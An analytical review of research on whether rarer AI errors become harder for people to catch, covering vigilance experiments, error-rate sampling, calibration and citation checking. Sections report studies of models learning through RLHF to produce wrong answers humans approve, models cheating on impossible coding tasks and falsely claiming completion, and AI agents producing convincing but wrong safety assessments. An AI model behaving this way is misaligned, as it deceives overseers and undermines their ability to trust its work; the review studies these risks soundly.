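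Some evidence suggests that people rely more on a tool after seeing it make fewer mistakes, although their reliance may change less than it should. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people were shown ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

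The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool went on failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The average bid therefore differed by only 6 cents between one failure and five, although the value differed by 20 cents. Success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool, which may explain part of the gap. The stakes were the same for everyone, so the experiment does not show whether people who trust a tool more risk more on its output. Such risk-taking is the most serious way in which rarer errors could do more harm, and it has the least direct evidence.

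### Remedies

Telling people to be careful does little. Fleck and Mitroff warned participants that tools would be rare, told them to resist the habit of answering "no tool", and offered a break every 200 displays. Participants who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that general warnings about mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it helped them verify errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. However, few of the studies measured checking directly, and most recorded only whether people followed the advice.

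Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through oversight jobs to protect their attention, but they do not report a trial of rotation. The breaks in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment are weak evidence that short rests don't help much, but we can infer little from them about moving someone to different work for a week. Rotation might also preserve skills if people spend the time away doing the task themselves.

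There is better evidence for letting people undo a decision, at least in fast, repetitive work. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could correct their answers cut their misses from 27% to 10% by doing so. When people approve an agent's actions, the system could hold each action for a few seconds so they can change their minds. This would not help someone who never noticed the problem.

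Changing the feedback people receive can also move their threshold. Epping and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Users again had to identify cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned after each one whether they had been right. The rest were the images the researchers wanted labelled, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells throughout the experiment. Among the images with feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells for some users and 50% for others.

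Users who saw cancerous cells in 20% of the feedback images missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. Users who saw them in half of the feedback images missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The true share of cancerous cells never changed, so the experiment shows that feedback can shift people's threshold for calling a cell cancerous, but it does not measure the effect of rarity.

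The largest improvement came from correcting the answers afterwards. Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and Epping and colleagues adjusted these estimates with the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α × ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the original estimate, f is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the images with known answers. They first corrected each person's estimates separately. For users who saw cancerous cells in 20% of the feedback images, this made matters worse and raised the individual miss rate to nearly 60%. The researchers then averaged nine of the corrected estimates for each image, and these averages were far too low. In one example, roughly three quarters of the images with an average between about 29% and 43% really were cancerous. Applying the formula again, this time to the averages, brought the miss rate down to about 9%, with false alarms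 at around 3%. Pooled yes-or-no answers from users with the same feedback missed 28%.

This method suits images that people can judge quickly, but it would be very slow for references. At five minutes per judgement, nine judgements take 45 minutes, and adding one item with a known answer for every two real ones brings the total to more than an hour per reference. The method also works only when people can partly recognise the errors. If a checker has no idea that a source contradicts a claim, correcting their probability estimate won't reveal the error.

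Planting known errors among the real items is a simpler way to make errors seem less rare, but the results have been mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the search task, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback helped them find more of the rare targets, and these bursts also led to more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

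Planted errors also take time to check. Suppose 1% of the references in forty-reference reports are bad, and an editor adds ten fakes to each report so that about a fifth of the list is bad. Checking the fakes takes an extra 50 minutes per report. If that cuts the checker's miss rate from 30% to 10%, which would be a very good result, the checker catches one more real error every 12 or 13 reports, for about ten hours of extra checking. Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how often checkers miss errors. An editor who plants a hundred fakes over ten reports can count how many the checker misses, but can't do the same for real errors because nobody knows how many there were.

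## Whether the errors that remain are harder to recognise

How many errors people miss also depends on the kinds of error. Invented papers are easier to catch than real papers cited for claims they do not support. If better models reduce the first kind of error faster than the second, readers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors even if they check just as carefully.

### A filter that catches the easy errors

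Suppose a batch of reports contains 100 errors, 80 of them invented sources and 20 of them claims that their sources do not support. A check catches 95% of the invented sources and 30% of the unsupported claims:

| Kind of error | Before the check | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Unsupported claim | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 18 |

The check reduced the number of unsupported claims from 20 to 14, but their share of all errors rose from 20% to 78%. It caught 82% of the original errors, whereas a second check with the same catch rate for each type of error would find only 8 of the remaining 18, or 44%. The remaining errors are harder to find on average, although no individual error has become harder to find and the reports contain far fewer errors.

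A better model has the same effect as this check if it stops making easy-to-spot errors first. Web search has had roughly this effect on citations, cutting invented references much more than unsupported ones. But removing the easy errors gives no reason to expect more errors to get past a reader. That would happen only if models made more of the hard-to-spot errors, or if those errors became even harder to spot.

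Something similar happened when Google replaced its statistical translation system with a neural network in 2016. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared students who corrected the old system's Japanese translation of a 486-word English text with students who corrected the new system's.

| | Old system (43 students) | New system (28 students) |
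|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the translation | 31 | 10 |
| Errors the average student corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Errors left | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Effort, compared with translating from scratch | 75% | 79% |

The students missed a larger share of the new system's errors, but they left fewer than half as many in the text as with the old one. They rated the work no easier, although they had far fewer major errors to fix. Some of their effort went into reading the text and fixing minor errors, which rose from 12 to 17, so the ratings don't show how hard each major error was to find.

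Yamada suggests that the new system's errors were harder to notice because they resembled those of human translators. The students may also have missed more of them because errors were rarer. The two groups were small and worked three years apart, so differences between the students could explain some of the change.

An experiment with AI checkers largely rules out the idea that stronger models' errors are harder to catch because they are rarer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers. Where possible, they gave the checkers equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each problem. The checkers still caught a smaller share of the stronger models' errors. Harder problems don't seem to be the reason, because the share of errors caught had no clear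 relationship with difficulty. However, AI checkers can share the blind spots of the models they check, so people may not have the same trouble.

### Training that favours unnoticed errors

A stronger version of the argument is that training makes errors harder to spot. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

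When raters notice an error, they give the answer a low score and training makes similar answers less common, but an answer whose error they miss scores as well as a correct one. Training therefore removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest, much as the check in the example did. It can also teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing, if raters reward features that have little to do with accuracy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations.

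Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

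RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of their answers. The next table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
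| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The people judging the programs spent an average of 558 seconds on each one written after training, compared with 540 seconds before, so they had not become careless. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test that a person wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the person's tests. Wrong programs written after training also contained fewer of the mistakes that people looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and their code was harder to follow. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

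*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to a few hundred words. By GPT-4o's judgement, the shortened text lacked the information needed to answer at least 86% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Neither model could usually identify the right answer, so the model being trained could raise its score mainly by arguing more persuasively.

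Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full passages and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near 50%, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judgements. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. Wen and colleagues did show that people approved more wrong answers from their trained models, but we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the increase.

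The reward model's scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones, and some real situations may still resemble this. A rater who never opens the cited sources can't tell a supported claim from an unsupported one. Training could therefore plausibly reward persuasive errors in the form of claims that the cited sources don't support, though neither study tested this.

### Errors in automated alignment research

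Errors that reviewers miss would matter most where nobody can safely find out later that the work was wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) applies this concern to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under one proposal, AI agents would do more and more of this research, including judging whether the next generation of agents is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work.

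Much of this research has no clear test of success. Nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers test its honesty or study weaker models, and judge what the results imply. If people make systematic mistakes in these judgements, training on their feedback will teach agents the same mistakes. Reviewers with the same biases will then miss them, so the errors will be concentrated where review is weakest.

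Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might write a test of whether a model is scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. More advanced agents might rely on arguments that people can't follow. A large volume of research would also put reviewers under pressure to read it quickly.

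Many studies could also be wrong for the same reason, because the agents share training data and methods. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer could read every study carefully, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

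In most fields, later experiments expose this kind of mistake, but in alignment research, people might release a dangerous system before they discover that the assessment was wrong. The argument is weaker for ordinary reports and programs because their users often find out when something doesn't work.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests rather than an experiment of their own. In these tests, which used impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. The figures don't measure how often a reviewer would miss this behaviour, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch. They suggest a more direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

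### Omissions

An omission leaves nothing on the page to check. A reader can verify every reference in a report and never learn that it left out a study with the opposite result. The reader would have to know the subject or search the literature again to notice the gap.

AI medical scribes draft a clinician's notes from a consultation, and researchers can find what a note omits by comparing it with a transcript. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, most of them recorded with actors or simulated. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis.

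Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits they cite. Much of this gap may come from how they counted errors. One AI model suggested possible errors. The same model and a second one then reviewed each suggestion and rejected it if they could defend doing so, with a third model settling disagreements. The reviewing models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

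Suspected fabrications are easier to settle than suspected omissions, because reviewers can check whether the fact is in the transcript. For an omission, they have to judge whether the fact belongs in the note. The reviewers also rejected some suspected omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a clinician might not look there. If they had upheld suspected omissions at the same rate as suspected fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

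The reviewers' instructions affected the total even more. On a sample of 115 notes, one reviewing model upheld 9.3% of suspected errors when told to be strict and 79.0% when told to be lenient. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. The mix of errors could therefore differ between two audits entirely because of their methods, so forecasters can use such audits to track omissions only if the audits count omissions in the same way.

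Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing a note. They also have no comparable figures for older scribes, so their results don't show whether omissions are becoming a larger share of the errors.

### Reasons the remaining errors may matter less

Errors that are hard to notice may do less harm. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives some support for this. It reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected.

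Other errors that reviewers missed were more serious. In another case that Liu describes, three AI reviews found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. Among the medical notes, Fox and colleagues found 46 cases in which a scribe recorded a plan or a possibility as something already done, such as a heart test that nobody had yet booked. Although these entries look normal, 44 of the 46 were serious enough to affect a patient's care.

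Better models can also document their work in ways that make it easier to check. Formal proofs are the best example, because a computer can verify every step. OpenAI released ten mathematical results with such proofs in August 2026. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) calculates that people needed to read only 0.263% of the released code to judge whether the formal statements expressed the intended claims.

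That small part still needed rare expertise, because specialists had to compare each of the 218 definitions written for the project with its usual meaning. Mistakes here can be very subtle. Kallel and El Louadi describe an earlier formal proof about packing spheres in which a constant could vary with the packing, although the intended claim needed one constant for all packings. The proof checker could not detect this because the steps were valid for the statement as written.

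The August results have nevertheless held up fairly well. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of them and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any main result, though the assessments varied in depth. Documentation is less useful when the reader can't check it. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, some people trusted wrong answers because the model had invented statistics and quotations to support them.

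Reviewers can also learn where to look. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to pay particular attention to allergies and medication, physical examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as done. They did not test whether this helps, but specific warnings like this have looked more promising than general advice to be careful. However, such warnings go out of date. Yamada notes that the international standard for correcting machine translation expects people to know a system's common errors, but that these errors change quickly as the systems develop.

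### Measuring the time to find an error

Ordinary work records can't show whether errors are becoming harder to find, because the checking time per error found rises whenever errors become rarer. In a model of checking, Lijo separates the two by defining κ as the average time it takes to find an error that is present. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a ten-minute check finds 86% of errors. If κ doubles to 10 minutes, the same check finds 63%.

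The average κ can rise just because the mix of errors changes. If the check in the filter example takes ten minutes per item, its catch rates imply a κ of about 3 minutes for invented sources and 28 minutes for unsupported claims. The average across all errors rises from about 8 minutes before the check to 23 minutes after it, although neither kind has become harder to find. Researchers therefore need to measure κ separately for each kind of error. A rise within one kind would be evidence that errors of that kind are getting harder to recognise.

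A good study would have experts with no time limit find real errors in work from several generations of models. Other reviewers would then check the work without knowing which model produced it. The share of faulty items would be the same for every model, so that the rarity of errors could not affect the result. Researchers would record how long each reviewer took to find an error or give up. Under Lijo's model, they could estimate κ by dividing the total time spent on items with one error each by the number of errors found.

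Suppose reviewers spend 400 minutes on 100 faulty items from an older model and find 80 of the errors, so κ is 5 minutes per error found. If they spend 600 minutes on 100 faulty items from a newer model and find 60, κ doubles to 10 minutes. The calculation must include time spent on errors that reviewers missed, or the newer model's errors will look easier to find than they are. The study could still underestimate the rise in κ, because it would omit any errors that the experts also missed.

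## How many checks it takes to show that errors are rare

People can justify checking less only if they know that errors are rare, and they have to check output to find that out. The third version of the argument is that this takes more checks as models improve. If 20% of references are bad, a random sample of fifty will almost certainly include some. If 1% are bad, the sample will probably contain none, as it would if only 0.01% were bad.

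### The rule of three

Suppose someone checks n randomly chosen references and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all references is bad and errors are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so statisticians call it the rule of three.

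About 300 checks with no errors show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is below 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to safety tests of AI models and gets exact figures of 299 and 2,995. If checking a reference takes five minutes, 300 checks take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) says it takes about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs.

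Each failure allowed raises the number of tests needed. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) shows that meeting a 99% standard takes at least 299 tests with no failures, or 473 if one failure is allowed. To show with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

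A model can also meet the standard and still fail the test through bad luck. These are the chances of passing two tests of whether fewer than 1% of references are bad:

| True error rate | No errors in 299 checks | At most one error in 473 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% |

A model that is far better than the standard will usually pass either test, but one that only just meets it will usually fail, so showing that it qualifies would take a much larger sample. For a fixed standard, the rarer a model's errors are, the fewer outputs people need to check to show that it qualifies.

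These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a model that misremembers one law may cite several of its sections incorrectly. In the test of Thai law, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, which by the rule of three suggests a rate of invented sections below 0.05%. But those citations came from only 500 cases. If errors cluster within cases, it is safer to count cases, which suggests that fewer than 0.6% of cases would contain an invented section. *Learning to Read Events* likewise counts each test as one trial, although a test contains about 43,700 events.

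### Measuring the rate

A forecaster may want to know the error rate itself, not just that it is below some limit. To estimate a rate p to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, the number of checks is about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

This gives about 860 checks at an error rate of 10%, 9,500 at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. Each sample would contain roughly 90 errors, because the precision depends on the number of errors in the sample. Finding that many takes more checks when errors are rarer.

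The trend reverses if the required precision is a fixed number of percentage points. Estimating an error rate to within one point takes about 3,500 checks when the rate is 10% but 380 when it is 1%. So the third version of the argument is true only if people demand more precision as errors become rarer. Some will have reason to, since a company that starts using ten times as many reports may want a tenth of the error rate, and a developer comparing two very good models has to measure small differences. But an analyst who is willing to stop checking once the error rate falls to 1% doesn't need to show that it is as low as 0.1%.

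Kaur's calculations show that a test with no failures does little to distinguish one very low failure rate from another. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, but only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

Better tests can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose a bad model fails a hard test 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time. A single pass is nine times as likely to come from the good model. By Kaur's calculation, it takes about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and a hard test can show which model is better without showing how often either one fails in ordinary use.

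Researchers may also be able to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful response, even when that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so they could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. They studied behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, so the method would need testing on bad references.

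### The "verification tax"

A reader who can't check everything might check only the claims a model is unsure about. This works if the model's stated confidence is reliable. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that this reliability becomes harder to establish as models improve.

*Calibration error* is the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in half its claims and is right about 97% of those, and states 80% confidence in the other half and is right about 80%. The gaps are about two points and zero, so its calibration error is about one point. Low calibration error alone doesn't help a reader choose what to check. A model that is right 99% of the time and states 99% confidence in every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't show which claims are more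 likely to be wrong. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) use the term *sharpness* for what this model lacks, in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*.

According to Wang, even the best method of estimating calibration error will, in the worst case, be off by about

(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

Here ε is the model's error rate, and m is the number of labelled items, meaning answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. L is the most the calibration gap can change, in points, for each one-point change in stated confidence.

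The cube root comes from a trade-off in choosing how many groups to use. To estimate the gap at each level of confidence, a tester groups answers with similar confidence. With B groups, combining answers blurs real differences by up to L/B, and random error is about √(εB/m). Using more groups reduces the blurring but increases the random error, because each group contains fewer answers. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, and solving for B gives Wang's formula. Random error accumulates across groups because calibration error ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel.

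Wang applied the formula to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. With an error rate of 16% and L = 1.4, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the calibration error. The same questions measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.6 points.

If a model is wrong 1% of the time, an estimate that could be off by two percentage points is not much use. Wang therefore asks for an uncertainty no larger than the error rate, ε. Setting the formula equal to ε gives m = L/ε². For L = 1, that is about 10,000 labels at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out constant factors.

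Those numbers assume that the tester doesn't choose which answers to check. Wang argues that a tester who chooses which confidence levels to examine can do much better. The tester would use half the labels to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level, and the other half to measure by how much. With m labels and an error rate of ε, the uncertainty would then be about √(ε/m), and the tester would need about 1/ε labels, or 100 at an error rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

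Wang's most alarming result is that when a system works in K steps, and each step can magnify changes in the previous one by a factor of L, the number of labels needed grows with L^K. If L is 2, a ten-step agent would need 1,024 times as many labels as a single step.

### How far the result reaches

The formula applies to calibration, so it doesn't make individual outputs harder to check. A reader who opens a cited paper can see whether it supports the claim, however badly calibrated the model is, and someone who only wants the overall error rate can use the rule of three. Wang sometimes blurs this distinction. For example, Wang compares differences in models' accuracy with the much larger uncertainty in calibration and concludes that 77% of comparisons on individual MMLU subjects are noise.

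Even for calibration, the number of labels needed rises as models improve only because Wang requires more precise measurements for better models. For a fixed precision δ, the formula gives m = Lε/δ³. Measuring calibration error to within one point would take about 100,000 labels at an error rate of 10% but 10,000 at 1%.

The figure of 1/ε² may also be too high. Wang's proof treats stated confidence as spread over a range of fixed width, with about the same small chance of error throughout. But if a model is wrong 0.1% of the time and is roughly calibrated, it must state confidence very close to 100% on nearly all its answers. The gap between confidence and accuracy then can't vary much, so a tester needs fewer groups, and the number of labels may be closer to 1/ε.

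Wang's proof for chosen queries wrongly assumes that a smooth calibration curve can't stay near zero for long. Smoothness only limits how fast the curve can change, and a well-calibrated model's curve stays near zero everywhere. Wang's experiment on MMLU found that choosing queries helped, but choosing them hasn't been proved to reduce the number of checks in general.

The number of labels needed to test calibration depends on how calibration is measured. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a model's predictions are from the nearest calibrated ones. With this measure, telling a perfectly calibrated model from one that is off by δ takes on the order of 1/δ² labels. With common measures that group answers, it takes at least about 1/δ^2.5.

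The paper also has careless mistakes, some of them in its references. Four of the sixteen references give the wrong authors or title for a real paper. For example, Wang credits the paper by Hu and colleagues to Hu and two people who did not write it.

#### Self-evaluation

Wang also claims that a model's evaluation of itself, or another model's evaluation of it, gives "zero information" about its calibration unless somebody supplies correct answers. The proof compares two worlds in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but is perfectly calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other. An evaluator that sees only the questions and answers can't tell the two worlds apart, so its estimate of the model's calibration must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

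This is correct, but it describes the worst case for an evaluator with no other information. An evaluator that looks up a reference in a database gets information about the world. A model's confidence can also help a reader find errors, even if nobody has measured its calibration. In Wang's MMLU data, the models were more often right when more confident, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Wang found few significant correlations between confidence and the size of the calibration gap, but some of those calculations seem to have used only three to five groups of answers, too few to detect much.

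An imperfect evaluator becomes useful once people have measured its mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds an AI judge's rates of correct and false alarms into the estimate. In the simplest version,

error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad references, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 6.5% of references overall. The estimated error rate is then 2%. If the judge's false alarm rate is actually 6% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.7%. So when errors are rare, people need to check many good references to measure the false alarm rate precisely, which offsets some of the checking the judge saves.

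#### Agents that work in steps

The number of checks grows exponentially with the length of a chain if small changes grow at every step. Wang multiplies together the largest possible effect of each step, which gives an upper limit on L for the whole system, but the actual L may be far lower. The only real example is a chain of two models, in which L was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for one model. That chain is too short to show how the number of checks grows over ten steps.

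Tool use breaks the smoothness assumption because a slightly different search query can return a completely different page, so L has no limit. Wang concludes that no number of labels would be enough to verify such a system from end to end. But a tester can check only the finished work. If 299 random reports from a ten-step agent are all acceptable, the tester can be as confident as with a single model that fewer than 1% of the agent's reports are unacceptable. Testing the steps separately would take 299 clean checks of each, or 2,990 in total, if the steps fail independently and behave the same way in tests as in use, which is ten times as many checks rather than 1,024 times as many.

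Extra steps can even reduce the evidence needed to show that an agent is unlikely to finish a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers dangerous tasks that an agent can finish only by succeeding at every step. Suppose a task has four steps and an agent fails all ten tests of each. If every failure sends it back to the start, those forty results show, at 97.5% confidence, that it has less than a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same conclusion for only ten attempts. This reasoning does not apply to ordinary reports, where an error at any one step can spoil the result.

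### Sharing the cost

The best reply to the third version of the argument is that each user doesn't have to repeat the test. Three thousand checks take 250 hours, which is far too long for an analyst who writes a few reports a year. If people use the same model for a million reports, the test takes less than a second per report, compared with 200 minutes to check all forty references in one report.

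Wang's formula gives a million labels for an error rate of 0.1%. At five minutes each, they would take more than 83,000 hours. Even that becomes feasible when spread over a million reports, because it comes to five minutes per report, the time it takes to check one reference.

Medicine already shares evidence in this way, so patients don't have to repeat a drug's trials themselves. If nobody in the trials has a particular side effect, regulators use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The limit is much higher for small groups. If a trial of 3,000 people includes 150 over eighty and nobody has the side effect, the upper limit is 0.1% overall but 2% for the over-eighties.

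#### New models

Developers replace their models every few months, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. For example, the error rate for legal citations rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Repeating the test for each new version of a popular model is practical, since ten people could do 3,000 checks in less than a week.

Measuring the difference between two models ten times more precisely takes a thousand times as many labels. Wang inverts this relationship in claiming that measuring only how the new model differs from the old one could cut the number of labels a thousandfold. Reusing old results helps only if the difference between the models varies less with confidence than the original gap did, or if testers already know that the difference is small.

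#### Changes in use

A test result also applies only to the kind of work sampled. GPT-5.1 got about 7% of citations wrong in legal drafting and about 23% in scientific text, so certifying it for one based on results from the other could be badly misleading. Prompts, search settings and report length can also change the error rate. Developers may train models to pass a well-known test without making them more reliable elsewhere. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that approval should therefore be limited to a specific use, monitored after release and revocable.

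Monitoring can take fewer checks than the original test. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for continuously testing whether a system treats groups equally, and the same idea works for error rates. For example, an auditor starts with $1 and bets that more than 1% of references are bad. Each bad reference multiplies the money by five, and each good one reduces it by about 4%. If the true rate is 1%, the bet is fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the rate has risen. The auditor can look at the total after every check without invalidating the test. If the rate jumps to 5% just as the betting starts, the total will reach $20 after fewer than a hundred checks on average.

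#### Small fields

An average error rate can hide large differences between fields. If 3,000 checks are spread evenly over 32 fields, each gets about 94, and finding no errors would show only that each field's error rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% in every field would take about 96,000 checks. Similarly, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that making a model calibrated within many groups can take substantially more data than making it calibrated overall.

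This is still practical in large fields, where the 96,000 checks would add about half a minute to each of a million reports. But if people write only a hundred reports a year on an obscure topic, sharing 3,000 checks among them would add 150 minutes to each report, not much less than the 200 minutes it takes to check every reference. A shared test therefore saves little time on obscure topics, where models invent references most often.

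## What automated checking can take over

People who work on obscure topics would gain most from software that checks each reference, because shared tests save them little time. Checking a cited claim can involve five questions, listed roughly from easiest to hardest: whether the source exists, whether its details are right, whether quotations are exact, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the whole argument is sound. Software handles the easiest ones well and with few resources. It often lacks both the source text and the judgement needed for the harder ones.

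### Whether the source exists

A program can test a web link by requesting the page. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker that does this in 83 lines of code and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so that the models could replace bad links before finishing:

| Model | Dead links without the checker | Dead links with it |
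|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates with the checker are probably a little higher. It could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser, about 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each rate. The figure for GPT-5.1 is also doubtful because a separate breakdown of its final answers counts 1.8% of links as probably invented, and every invented link should also count as dead.

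The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected, through as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were dead. A program that deleted dead links would avoid this problem.

For papers and court cases, the program needs a database, and a genuine source may be missing from it. Liu and colleagues had this problem with LePhantomCite, a test of 1,300 short legal texts. Most are excerpts from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, in which the researchers planted five kinds of citation error. CourtListener, a free archive of US court opinions, had no record of 132 genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged only 25% because it more often looked for the case elsewhere.

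GPT-5 caught every non-existent case when it could search, according to Liu and colleagues' earlier summary of the results. But the planted fakes cited law report series that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. A fake that cites a real series would probably be harder to catch.

### Whether the details match

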